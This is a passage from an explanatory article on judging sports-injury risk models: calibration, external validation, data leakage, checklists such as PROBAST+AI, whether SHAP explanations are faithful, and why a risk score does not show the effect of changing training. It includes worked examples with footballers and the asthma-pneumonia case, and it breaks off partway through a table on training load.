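Net benefit requires a finished model and an agreed threshold. Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, propose a measure called actionability for an earlier stage, when developers may be comparing hundreds of versions. They define actionability as the model's ability to improve on the clinician's judgment alone, and measure it by how much the model reduces uncertainty. Actionability in this sense is different from whether an explanation helps someone choose an action that improves the outcome.

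They have in mind models that choose among several diagnoses in places like intensive care. Their example is a critically ill patient with a fever, which could come from an infection, a cancer, heart failure or a drug. The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

H = −Σ p(s | o) log p(s | o)

Here s is a possible diagnosis, o is what the clinician has observed, and the sum runs over all the reasonable diagnoses. Actionability is the difference between two entropies:

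Δ = H(clinician alone) − H(with the model)

Developers would get the first entropy by asking a sample of clinicians to list the diagnoses and their probabilities. They would then average the difference over all patients in the test data. Ehrmann and colleagues repeat the calculation for treatment, with s as the patient's future state, and compare the treatment the clinician would choose with the one the model recommends.

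Suppose a clinician gives infection a 50% probability and two other causes 25% each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. If the model changes these probabilities to 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy falls to 0.57 bits, a gain of 0.93 bits.

The gain is the same even if the patient has one of the other causes. Ehrmann and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that such a model "may just be confidently wrong". A crude model that always gives one diagnosis a probability of 100% would get the best possible result. The researchers also accept that lower uncertainty may change nothing, for example if the doctor would order the same tests anyway, and that a good screening tool can rightly increase uncertainty.

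That last problem affects injury scores. When the warning raises the footballer's estimated risk from 4% to 12%, entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.53 bits, so the coach becomes less certain about that player even if the warning is correct and useful. The squad's average entropy can still fall, because most players will score below 4%. Ehrmann and colleagues intend their measure only as an early filter and call net benefit the best single measure of clinical usefulness. Entropy adds little for someone deciding whether to buy or use a finished tool.

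### Does 12% mean 12%?

Comparing a score with a threshold only makes sense if the score is calibrated. Suppose every score is twice the player's true risk. The footballer's true risk is then 6%, which is below both thresholds, and the coach cuts the running unnecessarily. The AUC would not reveal the error, because doubling every score leaves the players in the same order. Even so, researchers report discrimination, which the AUC measures, more often than calibration, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

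A calibration plot compares predicted risk with how often the event occurred, and a well-calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. A club can make a rough version from its own records. Twenty-five players over 40 weeks give 1,000 player-weeks. If 100 of these had scores of about 12%, staff should find about 12 injuries among them. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 6 to 18, so one season of data can reveal a large error in the score but not a small one. Staff should make this check before they act on the score, because if they cut training for high-risk players and it works, fewer of those players will get injured and even an accurate model will appear to overestimate risk.

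Developers often cause poor calibration by rebalancing the training data. Because injuries are rare, many developers give them more weight or add artificial ones, often with SMOTE, a popular method that interpolates between real cases. If rebalancing raises the share of injuries from 4% to 50%, the odds of injury in the training data become 24 times too high. A player with a true risk of 12% could then get a score of about 77%, unless the developer corrects for this afterwards. Ten of the 15 studies reviewed in *Machine Learning Applications in Non-Contact Lower Limb Sports Injury Prediction* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used rebalancing or a similar adjustment. A supplier who did so should be able to show a calibration plot based on the original, unbalanced data.

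### Testing on other people

Most developers begin with internal validation, which means testing the model on part of the data they collected to build it. In cross-validation, for example, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. This shows whether the model has just memorised its training data, but not how it will perform at a club with different training methods, GPS units or rules for recording an injury.

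External validation can show whether a score is accurate enough, but only for the places where someone has done it. The Epic Sepsis Model's AUC, for example, varied by 0.10 between health systems. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) even states that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A supplier's claim that a tool is "validated" should prompt questions about where, when and on whom it was validated.

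A pooled result can also hide how accurate a model is in a new group. Dhahbi, Jebabli and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Sports Injuries*, cite a model that predicted shin pain in 230 military trainees with an AUC of 0.92 as evidence of external validity. But that figure combines two groups of trainees, and a club would want the result for the second group alone.

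### Counting injuries instead of rows

The number of injuries in the data and the number of different people who had them limit an injury model, even if the monitoring system's supplier advertises millions of data points.

A traditional rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each variable the model considers. The college study had 37 injuries and 23 candidate variables, or 1.6 injuries per variable. Even after automatic selection cut the list to between four and nine variables, there were only 4.1 to 9.3 injuries per variable. As a result, the model's AUC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.79, so the model could be barely useful or fairly good.

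Pooling data across a league helps because it can provide more injuries to study than a single club will ever have. Dhahbi and colleagues describe a study that used a simple probability model to estimate how often one injury leads to another. It covered 4,700 injuries among 1,258 professional footballers in Qatar's top league over nine seasons.

### Leaks between training and test data

Data leakage happens when information from the test data is used to build the model, which makes the model look better than it is. In sport, a common cause is having the same athlete in both the training data and the test data. Suppose one player had three injuries and the developer splits the weekly records at random, so that some of that player's weeks go into each set. The model can learn to recognise the player by stable traits such as height and top speed, and then score well in the test without learning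 anything that applies to a new signing.

The remedy is to keep all of an athlete's records in either the training data or the test data. A club that plans to use the model only on its current squad may reasonably care more about how well it predicts for those players than for new ones. The developer should then train on earlier seasons and test on later ones, since a random split would let the model use future records to predict past ones. Tsenos and colleagues reviewed 11 team-sport studies and found that only three separated the data by time or made predictions in advance.

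Preparing the data can also cause leakage. If a developer creates artificial injury records before splitting the data into training and test sets, some will be blended from real injuries that end up in the test set. Using the full dataset to choose variables has a similar effect.

A related fault is using variables that staff record after the injury. A player who stops with an injury after 20 minutes covers little distance that day, so the day's total distance will be an excellent predictor of injury on the same day. The coach can't use that prediction, because nobody knows the total until training is over. Evening questionnaires and treatment bookings cause the same problem. For each input, the club should check whether the value is available before the coach has to decide.

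### 380,193 minutes and 22 injury reports

*When Minute-Resolution Monitoring Meets Session-Level Injury Labels* (Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes, 2026) deals with nearly all of these problems in one dataset. It uses the 2020 season of SoccerMon, a public collection of data from elite Norwegian women's football, with 380,193 minutes of sensor data from 3,743 individual training sessions and matches by 48 players. Only 22 of those sessions had an injury report on the same day, and these came from five players on one team.

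The reports gave the date of each injury but not the time. Labelling every minute of an injury session as an "injury minute" would have created thousands of artificial positive examples. The researchers instead kept one record per player per session and tested how well a model could identify the injury sessions from the first 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 minutes of data. They tested each model only on players it had not trained on, with one of the five injured players in each of five test groups. The other team had no injuries, so they could not use it to test discrimination externally.

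The table gives the AUC for three of their models. Logistic regression is a standard statistical formula, a random forest combines many decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance to work with small tables.

| Minutes of data | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.499 | 0.557 | 0.607 | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.367 |
| Random forest | 0.505 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.534 | 0.631 |
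| TabPFN | 0.565 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.599 | 0.610 |

More data did not reliably help. After 40 minutes, logistic regression did worse than chance, meaning it tended to rank the injury sessions below the others. The pattern persisted when the researchers used only sessions that lasted the full hour, and when they reassigned the uninjured players to different test groups 100 times. However, the study had only five injured players, and the confidence intervals were wide.

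The results also depended on choices that a supplier could make without mentioning them. Giving each player equal weight, instead of each session, raised the 20-minute AUC for logistic regression from 0.557 to 0.746. Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Workload, sleep and wellness data gave an AUC of about 0.70 without any data from the session itself. However, much of this information was missing, and nobody could verify that players had entered their sleep reports before training. Adding artificial injury cases improved the random forest slightly at some time points and made logistic regression worse at others.

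Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes do not offer their models as a warning system. Players reported their own injuries, without a medical diagnosis, and several reports from one player may describe the same injury. Even the 30-minute data may include running after the injury. Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes conclude that the main obstacle is the shortage of precise injury records, which a better algorithm would not fix.

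### What reviews of injury models found

Several reviews from 2026 found that the field's models have high AUCs but have been weakly tested. Dhahbi and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.95 for models based on decision trees, the most common type. The best model in Yuan and colleagues' review reached 0.91. *Machine learning applications in sport* (Cattle, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review with a lower range, from 0.52 to 0.87 across 11 papers.

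A club would probably get lower accuracy than the top of these ranges suggests. Dhahbi and colleagues also describe a study of 314 young basketball and floorball players, with detailed motion analysis and three years of follow-up. Its best model had an average AUC of 0.63. The rugby models of Leckey and colleagues reached 0.66 at best and the college study 0.70. An AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 is therefore a more realistic expectation.

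Dhahbi and colleagues judged the validation adequate in 14 of their 39 studies, and only five had any external validation. Yuan and colleagues rated four of 15 studies at low risk of bias, three at high risk and eight as unclear, often because of small samples or poorly reported missing data. The studies in Tsenos and colleagues' review had between 18 and 133 athletes, and eight of the 11 were retrospective. Cattle and colleagues add that many models use wide prediction windows and broad definitions of injury. A prediction that a player may be injured at some point in the season doesn't help a coach plan a particular training session.

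In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine*, Lindskog, Heder Ternell and colleagues (2026) examined whether tools from 97 studies of injury, diagnosis and recovery were ready for use. Few studies reported calibration, most relied on past data and internal validation, and only one attempted to prevent injuries. The field would have seemed much more mature if judged by AUCs alone. Lindskog and colleagues concluded that most of the tools are at an early stage and should support decisions rather than make them.

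Medicine has more data but many of the same faults. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of reviews that found most AI prediction studies had a high risk of bias. The reasons included small samples, badly handled missing data and inadequate performance measures.

### Two checklists

Someone who has to approve a tool can use TRIPOD+AI for these checks. It lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model. These include the intended users and purpose, a justification of the sample size, the number of people and events in each analysis, performance with confidence intervals, and enough detail for others to run the model. Developers should also describe how users ought to handle poor or unavailable inputs, such as the footballer's three missing questionnaires.

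Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI does not measure a study's quality, since a researcher can report a weak study in full. The college study followed TRIPOD+AI, which is partly why readers can see the study's limits.

PROBAST+AI, the tool for judging quality, has 34 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Sixteen are about how the model was built, and 18 are about how it was tested. Moons and colleagues separate the two because a sound test can show that a badly built model performs poorly, while a careless test can make a good model look better than it is. The questions cover most of the faults above, including leakage, rebalancing and whether each predictor is available when the model is used. A single "no" is not enough to dismiss a study, but the assessor should then examine it more closely.

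The tool also includes questions about whether the people, predictors and outcome match the intended use. A model of season-long injury in adult men could pass every other question and still be unsuitable for weekly decisions in a girls' academy. Moons and colleagues suggest that healthcare professionals apply the tool before buying or using a model. Both checklists are for healthcare, but nearly all the questions also make sense for a football club. A supplier who can't answer them has probably not done the work they cover.

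### Why an explanation cannot repair a poor score

None of PROBAST+AI's 34 questions is about explanations. That is reasonable, because an explanation describes how the model reached its score, not whether the score is right. SHAP values add up to the difference between the baseline and the score even when the score is wrong. If the footballer's true risk were 6% and the baseline of 4% were correct, six of the eight percentage points in the list would be error, but the list would look the same as one for a correct score.

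The college study comes close to a real example. Its researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an injury, 0 for none), so lower is better. Their model scored 0.171. Giving every athlete the average risk of 23% would have scored 0.177, and a version of the model trained without artificial cases scored 0.178. The model therefore added very little information about individual athletes beyond the average risk.

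The paper nevertheless ranks ten factors by SHAP value and gives a physiological rationale for most of them. Previous injury comes first, followed by uneven impact between the two legs. The lower part of the list is unstable, since the selection procedure kept deep squat score, age, sex and body mass index in fewer than half of its 25 rounds. The paper states these limits and does not present the model as a clinical tool, but a coach who saw only the ranking chart would not know about them.

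The researchers chose XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, partly because they wanted to study interactions between factors. They acknowledge that it was not clearly more accurate than logistic regression. That is a fair choice for research into the causes of injury, but a club choosing a tool should put accuracy first. Of the 15 studies in Yuan and colleagues' review, 13 addressed interpretability but only four had a low risk of bias. Researchers disagree about whether clubs should use black-box models at all, but a model that people can interpret has to pass the same accuracy checks.

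An explanation can sometimes reveal a fault in the model. If "short session" tops the list for every injured player, an alert physiotherapist may realise that the model is using data from after the injury. The developer then has to remove the variable, retrain the model and test it again. But the same fault might appear as "low running distance", which the coach might read as a sensible warning that the player is undertrained, and respond by adding more running.

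## Checking that the explanation is faithful to the model

A physiotherapist can use a list of factors to spot a fault in a model only if the list describes the model correctly. Accuracy tests don't check this, because they only compare scores with outcomes. The check has to start with how the software calculates the list. For a small model, anyone can calculate SHAP values by hand.

### The Shapley formula by hand

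Suppose a very simple injury model has only two inputs, high-speed running and sleep, and gives these weekly risks:

| | Slept well | Slept poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Usual running | 4% | 5% |
| More running than usual | 6% | 12% |

The inputs interact, because extra running adds 2 percentage points after good sleep but 7 after poor sleep. A player who ran more than usual and slept poorly gets 12%, which is 8 points above the baseline of 4%. The Shapley formula divides those 8 points. The share of input j is:

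φ(j) = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

Here p is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out j (including the empty group), and |S| is its size. f(S) is the prediction when the software uses the player's real values for the inputs in S and baseline values for the rest. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when the software replaces the baseline value of j with the player's real value. The factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1) average that change over every order in which the software could replace the inputs' baseline values.

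Two inputs have two possible orders, so each change gets a weight of ½:

running = ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (12 − 5) = 4.5 points

sleep = ½ × (5 − 4) + ½ × (12 − 6) = 3.5 points

The method guarantees that the shares add up to the total, here 8, that two inputs with identical effects on f get equal shares, and that an input which never changes f gets zero. Of the 8 points, running alone accounts for 2, sleep alone for 1, and the combination for 5, which the formula splits evenly between them. The even split is a rule for dividing credit fairly and doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

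A coach who subtracts the 4.5 percentage points attributed to running from the 12% score will expect normal running to lower it to 7.5%, but the model would give 5%. Subtraction worked for the footballer with the five-factor list only because that model adds its inputs in log-odds.

### What the formula leaves to choice

The developer still has to decide what f(S) means, starting with the baseline group. Suppose the software compares the player with teammates who all slept well, but some of whom also ran more than usual that week:

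| Teammates who ran more than usual | Baseline | Running | Sleep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | +4.5 | +3.5 | 12% |
| Half | 5% | +2.25 | +4.75 | 12% |
| All | 6% | 0 | +6 | 12% |

After a hard week for the whole squad, running is no longer on the list, although the model and the player's score haven't changed. All three lists are correct. The first explains why this player's risk is higher than in a normal week, and the last why it is higher than the teammates'. A coach who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison the list explains.

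The scale matters less in this example. In log-odds, running gets 0.69 and sleep 0.50, so running's share of the total rises from 56% to 58%. But with three or more inputs, changing the scale can reverse the order of two factors.

Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Many clubs record both high-speed distance and sprint distance, and players who do more of one usually do more of the other. Suppose the two are so closely linked that, in standardised units, they are equal in every week of the club's data. The +0.40 for running on the footballer's list could then come from any of three models:

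| Model | High-speed distance | Sprint distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only high-speed distance | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Uses only sprint distance | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Uses both equally | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |

All three versions give the footballer a risk of 12%, and no accuracy test on this club's data could tell them apart. Retraining with a different random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) might be enough to turn one version into another. In the third version, poor sleep (+0.25) ranks above both running measures. A screen that shows only the top two factors would then list the old hamstring injury and poor sleep, and the coach would not see either running measure.

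The software also needs a way to fill in a correlated input that it treats as unknown. It can use baseline values regardless of the other inputs, but this tests the model on players who could not exist, such as one with a long sprint distance and hardly any high-speed distance. Or it can use values typical of similar players. High-speed distance can then be inferred from sprint distance, so each gets +0.20 even if the model uses only high-speed distance. Using baseline values stays closer to the model's formula, but a model can be built to apply a different rule to impossible players. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that used race to judge real people and a harmless rule for artificial ones, and the explanations often showed the harmless rule.

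A simple remedy for closely linked measures is to add their shares and show the total as one line for running, which would be +0.40 in all of these cases.

### Four tests for a buyer or analyst

| Test | What to do | Warning sign | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another baseline | Compare the player with the squad, then with the player's own usual week | A main factor appears or vanishes, and the screen doesn't name the baseline | The explanation software |
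| Another seed | Rerun the explanation, then retrain the model several times | The top factors change while the score barely moves | The data and training code |
| Another method | Compare SHAP with, for example, LIME | The methods put different factors at the top | The ability to score many altered cases |
| A changed input | Set one factor to its usual value and score the player again | The score hardly moves for a top factor, or moves a lot for one not listed | The ability to score a few altered cases |

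LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many small changes to a case and fits a simple linear formula to the model's answers.

The two halves of the seed test reveal different problems. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so for many complex models the software samples them at random. If the list changes when the analyst reruns it on the same model, the sample is too small, and the supplier can enlarge it. If the list changes only after retraining, the data don't determine a single model. Each list may be faithful to its own version of the model, but the coach has no reason to prefer one list over another. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) covers both problems and traces the variation to sources such as random starting values, the shuffling of the data and the resampling of the baseline group.

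Researchers usually compare ranked lists of factors by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed order. The correlation can stay high despite an important change. If the first and second of five factors swap places, it is still 0.90, and with 17 factors it is 0.998. An analyst should also count how often the same factors appear in the top two or three.

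A stricter check is to retrain the model on shuffled outcomes, so that it has nothing real to learn, and see whether the explanation changes. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study by Adebayo and colleagues that did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Many of the maps looked much the same after the shuffling, and even for untrained networks. Such a map can't show what the model learned, however convincing it looks. Other researchers later repeated the finding with medical images.

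### How stable explanations are in practice

Stability can depend on the type of model and on how closely the new cases resemble the training data. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, trained models on 5,396 matches from Europe's top five leagues, then applied them to 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. The models predicted goal difference, not injury, from counts of 17 types of event, such as shots, passes and saves. The researchers trained each model with five seeds and ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values. They also moved one input at a time towards a target based on elite matches and measured how much the prediction changed.

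| Average rank correlation | Elite matches | University matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, between seeds | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, between seeds | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Random forest, SHAP against the second method | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, SHAP against the second method | 0.83 | 0.32 |

This was not apparent from the models' accuracy. On elite matches, the two models had almost the same average error, 1.18 goals for the network and 1.20 for the forest. Yet on university matches, the network's rankings were nearly unrelated from one seed to the next. The forest's rankings stayed almost identical across seeds but matched the second method's poorly, so a stable list can still depend heavily on the choice of method. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different things. For example, the second method does not move an input that has already passed its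 target.

Tsai and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that university football has no consistent pattern in what wins matches. The network may also have been extrapolating, since the university matches varied in format and length, which would change the event counts. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample, the single team and differences in annotation could have contributed, and they did not report how accurate the models were on university matches. Whatever the cause, an academy that buys a model built on elite players should ask for the seed test to be run on data from its own players.

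Agreement between methods can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Explainable Machine-Learning based Detection of Knee Injuries in Runners* (Fuentes-Jiménez, García-de-Villa and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP, saliency maps and Grad-CAM to a neural network that used joint angles to tell injured runners from healthy ones. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's inner layers to identify which parts of the input most influence the prediction. The paper reports that the three methods were consistent. For example, all of them highlighted joints on the left side of the body at the same point in the stride.

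However, the researchers judged this by looking at heatmaps and reported no measure of agreement. Each heatmap was an average over the injured runners in one of five test groups, and averages can look alike even when the methods disagree about most individuals. A physiotherapist treats one runner at a time, and the study gives little reason to trust a single runner's explanation.

*Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between SHAP and LIME. But the main model was a logistic regression, which adds up its weighted inputs. In such a model, a SHAP value in log-odds is the input's coefficient multiplied by the athlete's distance from the average for that input, and LIME finds much the same coefficients. The researchers point out that the agreement is therefore partly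 automatic. They also ran both methods on a neural network.

The researchers also acknowledge a more serious limitation. They labelled athletes "high risk" using a weighted combination of the athletes' own measurements, without following them up for injuries. The explanation may well be faithful to the model, but the model largely learned the researchers' own formula.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular explanation methods often ranked factors differently outside sport too, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them.

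### A limit that better software cannot remove

Some of these problems would remain even if the shares were calculated perfectly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods that have two properties in common with SHAP: the shares add up to the full gap, and when two models are added together, their shares add too. They proved that when a model can be flexible enough, as neural networks can, someone who sees only the shares may do no better than guessing how a change in an input would affect the prediction.

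Even in a model with a single input, that input's share of the score doesn't show how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose a player covered 900 metres at high speed and gets a score of 12%, and the average prediction for the baseline group is 4%. Running's share is the difference, +8 percentage points. In one possible model, risk rises steadily with distance, so 800 metres would have given 10%. In another, risk peaks at 800 metres and then falls, so 800 metres would have given 14%. Running's share is the same in both models, but a slightly shorter run would lower the score in the first and raise it in the second.

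The theorem covers what can happen across many possible models, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP list misleads. It also matters little when the buyer knows the model is a simple sum, because an input's share and the player's distance from the baseline show the direction of its effect. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the specific question directly by scoring altered cases. The changed-input test is therefore the most useful of the four for a coach, although it still tests only the score.

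### The case for readable models

If explanations have these limits, a buyer could insist on a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original.

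That argument works well against LIME, which replaces the model with an approximation, but less well against SHAP values, which can be exactly right about the part of the model's behaviour they describe. The +8 for running was a problem because it was true of two very different models. A readable model avoids this problem because a physiotherapist could look at the curve for running and see whether it rises or falls at 900 metres.

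Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Most of the evidence on injury models fits her view. *Hamstring Strain Injury Risk in Soccer* cites systematic reviews in which machine learning rarely beat logistic regression on modest samples. Its own model had an AUC of 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.84, which is too wide to show a small advantage for any algorithm. Logistic regression also came first among the ten algorithms that Zhou and colleagues tested, but that is weak evidence because the labels came from a weighted combination.

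Detailed movement data may be an exception. For one knee condition, iliotibial band syndrome, the neural network for runners was 73.8% accurate when it used joint angles over time, compared with 61.1% for a linear model. The published precision and recall imply that the two models were tested on different mixes of injured and healthy runners. But the average of sensitivity and specificity, which allows for this, still works out at about 73% for the neural network and 61% for the linear model.

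Grote, a philosopher, gives several reasons not to assume that simple models are safer. When a deep learning model is outstanding at reading medical images, a regression or decision tree is unlikely to match it, and a less accurate model causes more wrong diagnoses. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also empirical, so a new type of model could overturn it for a given task. Even a model of a readable type can be too large to read. Grote cites research in which people struggled to find errors in fairly simple models because they had too much information to take in. Yan and colleagues' Cox formula, with its 221 interaction terms, would probably cause the same difficulty.

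Grote nevertheless favours models designed to be interpretable, mainly hybrids that build readable parts into a neural network. His example is a mammography model that compares each suspicious area with typical cases marked by radiologists. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network. He would still accept some loss of accuracy for a model whose workings are known and whose performance holds up in different hospitals. That preference is reasonable, but as Grote says, readability doesn't guarantee stable performance, so a hospital has to test for stability separately.

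### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanations can't reassure a doctor that a prediction is right for a particular patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, for example, without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume it responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations mainly as tools for developers and auditors.

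They are right about the single patient, but validation can't give that reassurance either. It measures how often a model is right across many patients, and the model may be wrong about this one.

Grote discusses a related argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribe drugs without fully knowing how they work, as long as trials show that they do, so on this view it would be a double standard to demand more of software. Grote replies that trial results carry over to new settings less reliably for software than for drugs, which are much less sensitive to conditions such as lighting. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable.

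Explanations can also help people find out why a model will fail elsewhere. Grote describes models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of the models relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. Even a crude heatmap can reveal that kind of error. Yan and colleagues used SHAP values during development to identify 22 of their 58 inputs as unimportant, and removing them made no significant difference to the accuracy of the Cox formula.

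Tsenos and colleagues found that researchers rarely test risk models in sport on independent data, so a rule of using only validated models would exclude most current ones. This lack of testing is a good reason to hesitate before buying one.

### Black boxes in sport

Bullock, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Black Box Prediction Methods in Sports Medicine Deserve a Red Card*, use "black box" both for models too complex to understand and for proprietary models, which may be quite simple but whose developers won't publish how they work or how well they performed. They argue that both kinds prevent independent evaluation and may threaten the care of athletes, and they call for transparency and collaboration.

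Jakim Berndsen and Derek McHugh work for Kitman Labs, which sells injury-risk software to sports teams. In *Comment on "Black Box Prediction Methods in Sports Medicine"* (2022), they agree that a model nobody can interpret is useless in sports medicine, but suggest that the original paper's criticism was too harsh. They argue that machine learning includes readable models such as decision trees, that LIME and SHAP can explain complex ones, and that developers can use existing knowledge about injuries to choose the inputs.

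Part of this reply supports Rudin. One of its main examples is the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs. Berndsen and McHugh (2022) write in *Injury Analytics in Sport*, a post on the company's website, that such models are nearly as accurate as the most advanced algorithms. If so, a club has little reason to accept a black box.

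According to the same post, the company's explanations show "exactly how and why the model has made a decision" for each athlete. That claim is too strong for a SHAP list, because the list depends on the baseline and can be identical for two models that behave in opposite ways. A supplier can also show a list of factors for every player while keeping the data, formula and test results secret, and the club then can't run most of the checks on that list.

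Berndsen and McHugh also argue that a single model for all clubs is practically impossible. A club with an excellent hamstring rehabilitation programme, for example, might find that previously injured players have a lower risk than others. The two accept this as long as the model adds value at that club. That is reasonable, but a single club has few injuries to learn from. Its model could show the same pattern just because three previously injured players happened to stay fit, and the list of factors would look the same in both cases. The club would need to test the model on later seasons to find out which explanation is right.

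The claim that simple models often predict only the majority class, labeling every player as uninjured, is less convincing. Logistic regression gives each player a probability, and it labels everyone as uninjured only if someone sets the threshold for predicting an injury too high.

Bullock and colleagues answered Berndsen and McHugh in the same journal, and the argument continued over another football paper. In *Comment on: Machine Learning for Understanding and Predicting Injuries in Football*, Bullock, Ward and colleagues (2024) object that SHAP and LIME reveal only associations, whatever their developers call them. They describe the results as exploratory, after-the-fact explanations that further studies need to confirm, and warn that acting on them could harm athletes. This objection is mostly about how people use explanations, since a SHAP list can be perfectly faithful to a model that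 has learned only associations.

In their published *Response*, Majumdar, Bakirov and Rees (2024) deny ever claiming to show causes. Like Berndsen and McHugh, they doubt that one model could serve every club, because playing styles and training differ so much. They also report sizeable discrepancies in which models did best when they repeated the analyses of two earlier studies on their own data. That supports their case for local models, but it is also a reason to distrust any list of factors from a single club's data until someone has repeated the work.

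For models that use training load, questionnaires and injury history, the evidence supports asking for a readable model first. A supplier who offers a black box should have to show that it predicts clearly better on later seasons or at other clubs. The supplier should also state the baseline on the screen, report what happened to the top factors after retraining, and let the club run altered cases through the model. Suppliers can do all of this without publishing their formula, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse.

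## Deciding whether the explanation justifies changing training or treatment

Suppose the footballer's club has confirmed that the model is well calibrated on the club's own past seasons and that the list of factors describes the model correctly. Without the +0.40 for high-speed running, the player's score would be 8.4% instead of 12%. A coach could easily take this to mean that sprinting less this week will make the player 30% less likely to get injured.

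The coach wants to know what would happen if they cut this player's running. The 8.4% is the model's estimate for players with the same history, sleep, age and readiness who ran their usual distance. Those players had their own reasons for running that distance, and nobody cut their running, so the 8.4% does not estimate the effect of that change.

Statisticians separate the two questions with a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular:

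prediction: P(injury | running = usual, other factors)

effect of acting: P(injury | do(running = usual), other factors)

The "do" means that someone sets the running to its usual level, whatever it would otherwise have been. The two probabilities are equal if players who share the other factors but ran different distances do not differ in any other way that affects injury. A randomised trial makes this roughly true by assigning running distances at random. In a club, coaches and players decide how much each player runs, often for reasons connected with injury.

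Three clubs could therefore have the same records, the same model and the same +0.40:

| Why some players ran more than usual | Why more of them got injured | What cutting the running would do |
|---|---|---|
| The coach added sprint drills | Tired hamstrings tear more easily | Lower the risk, perhaps to about 8.4% |
| They started two matches that week | They spent more minutes in matches | Very little, if they also start the next match |
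| They were catching up after missing training with a sore leg | The soreness was an early strain | Lower the risk only if running makes the strain worse |

Testing the model's accuracy or the faithfulness of its explanation can't distinguish these clubs, so the coach has to know why the player ran more.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known clinical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

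Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. A hospital that classified them as low-risk and sent them home would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

The most accurate model in that project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the same kind of data and found the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chest pain and heart disease. An expert could remove the terms for these patterns from the readable model by hand.

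The asthma rule was accurate and faithful, but using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous, because a risk score estimates what will happen under the care people currently get. The footballer's 12% likewise reflects whatever the physiotherapist already does for players with an old hamstring injury, and it may no longer be accurate if the physiotherapist does less because the score looks low.

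### When low training load looks dangerous

The same thing can happen with training load. Suppose a club divides its players into those with a low load and those with a high load, and some players in each group are recovering from an earlier injury:

| | Share recovering | Risk if recovering | Risk if healthy | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |
| High load | 10% | 15% | 4% | 5.1% |

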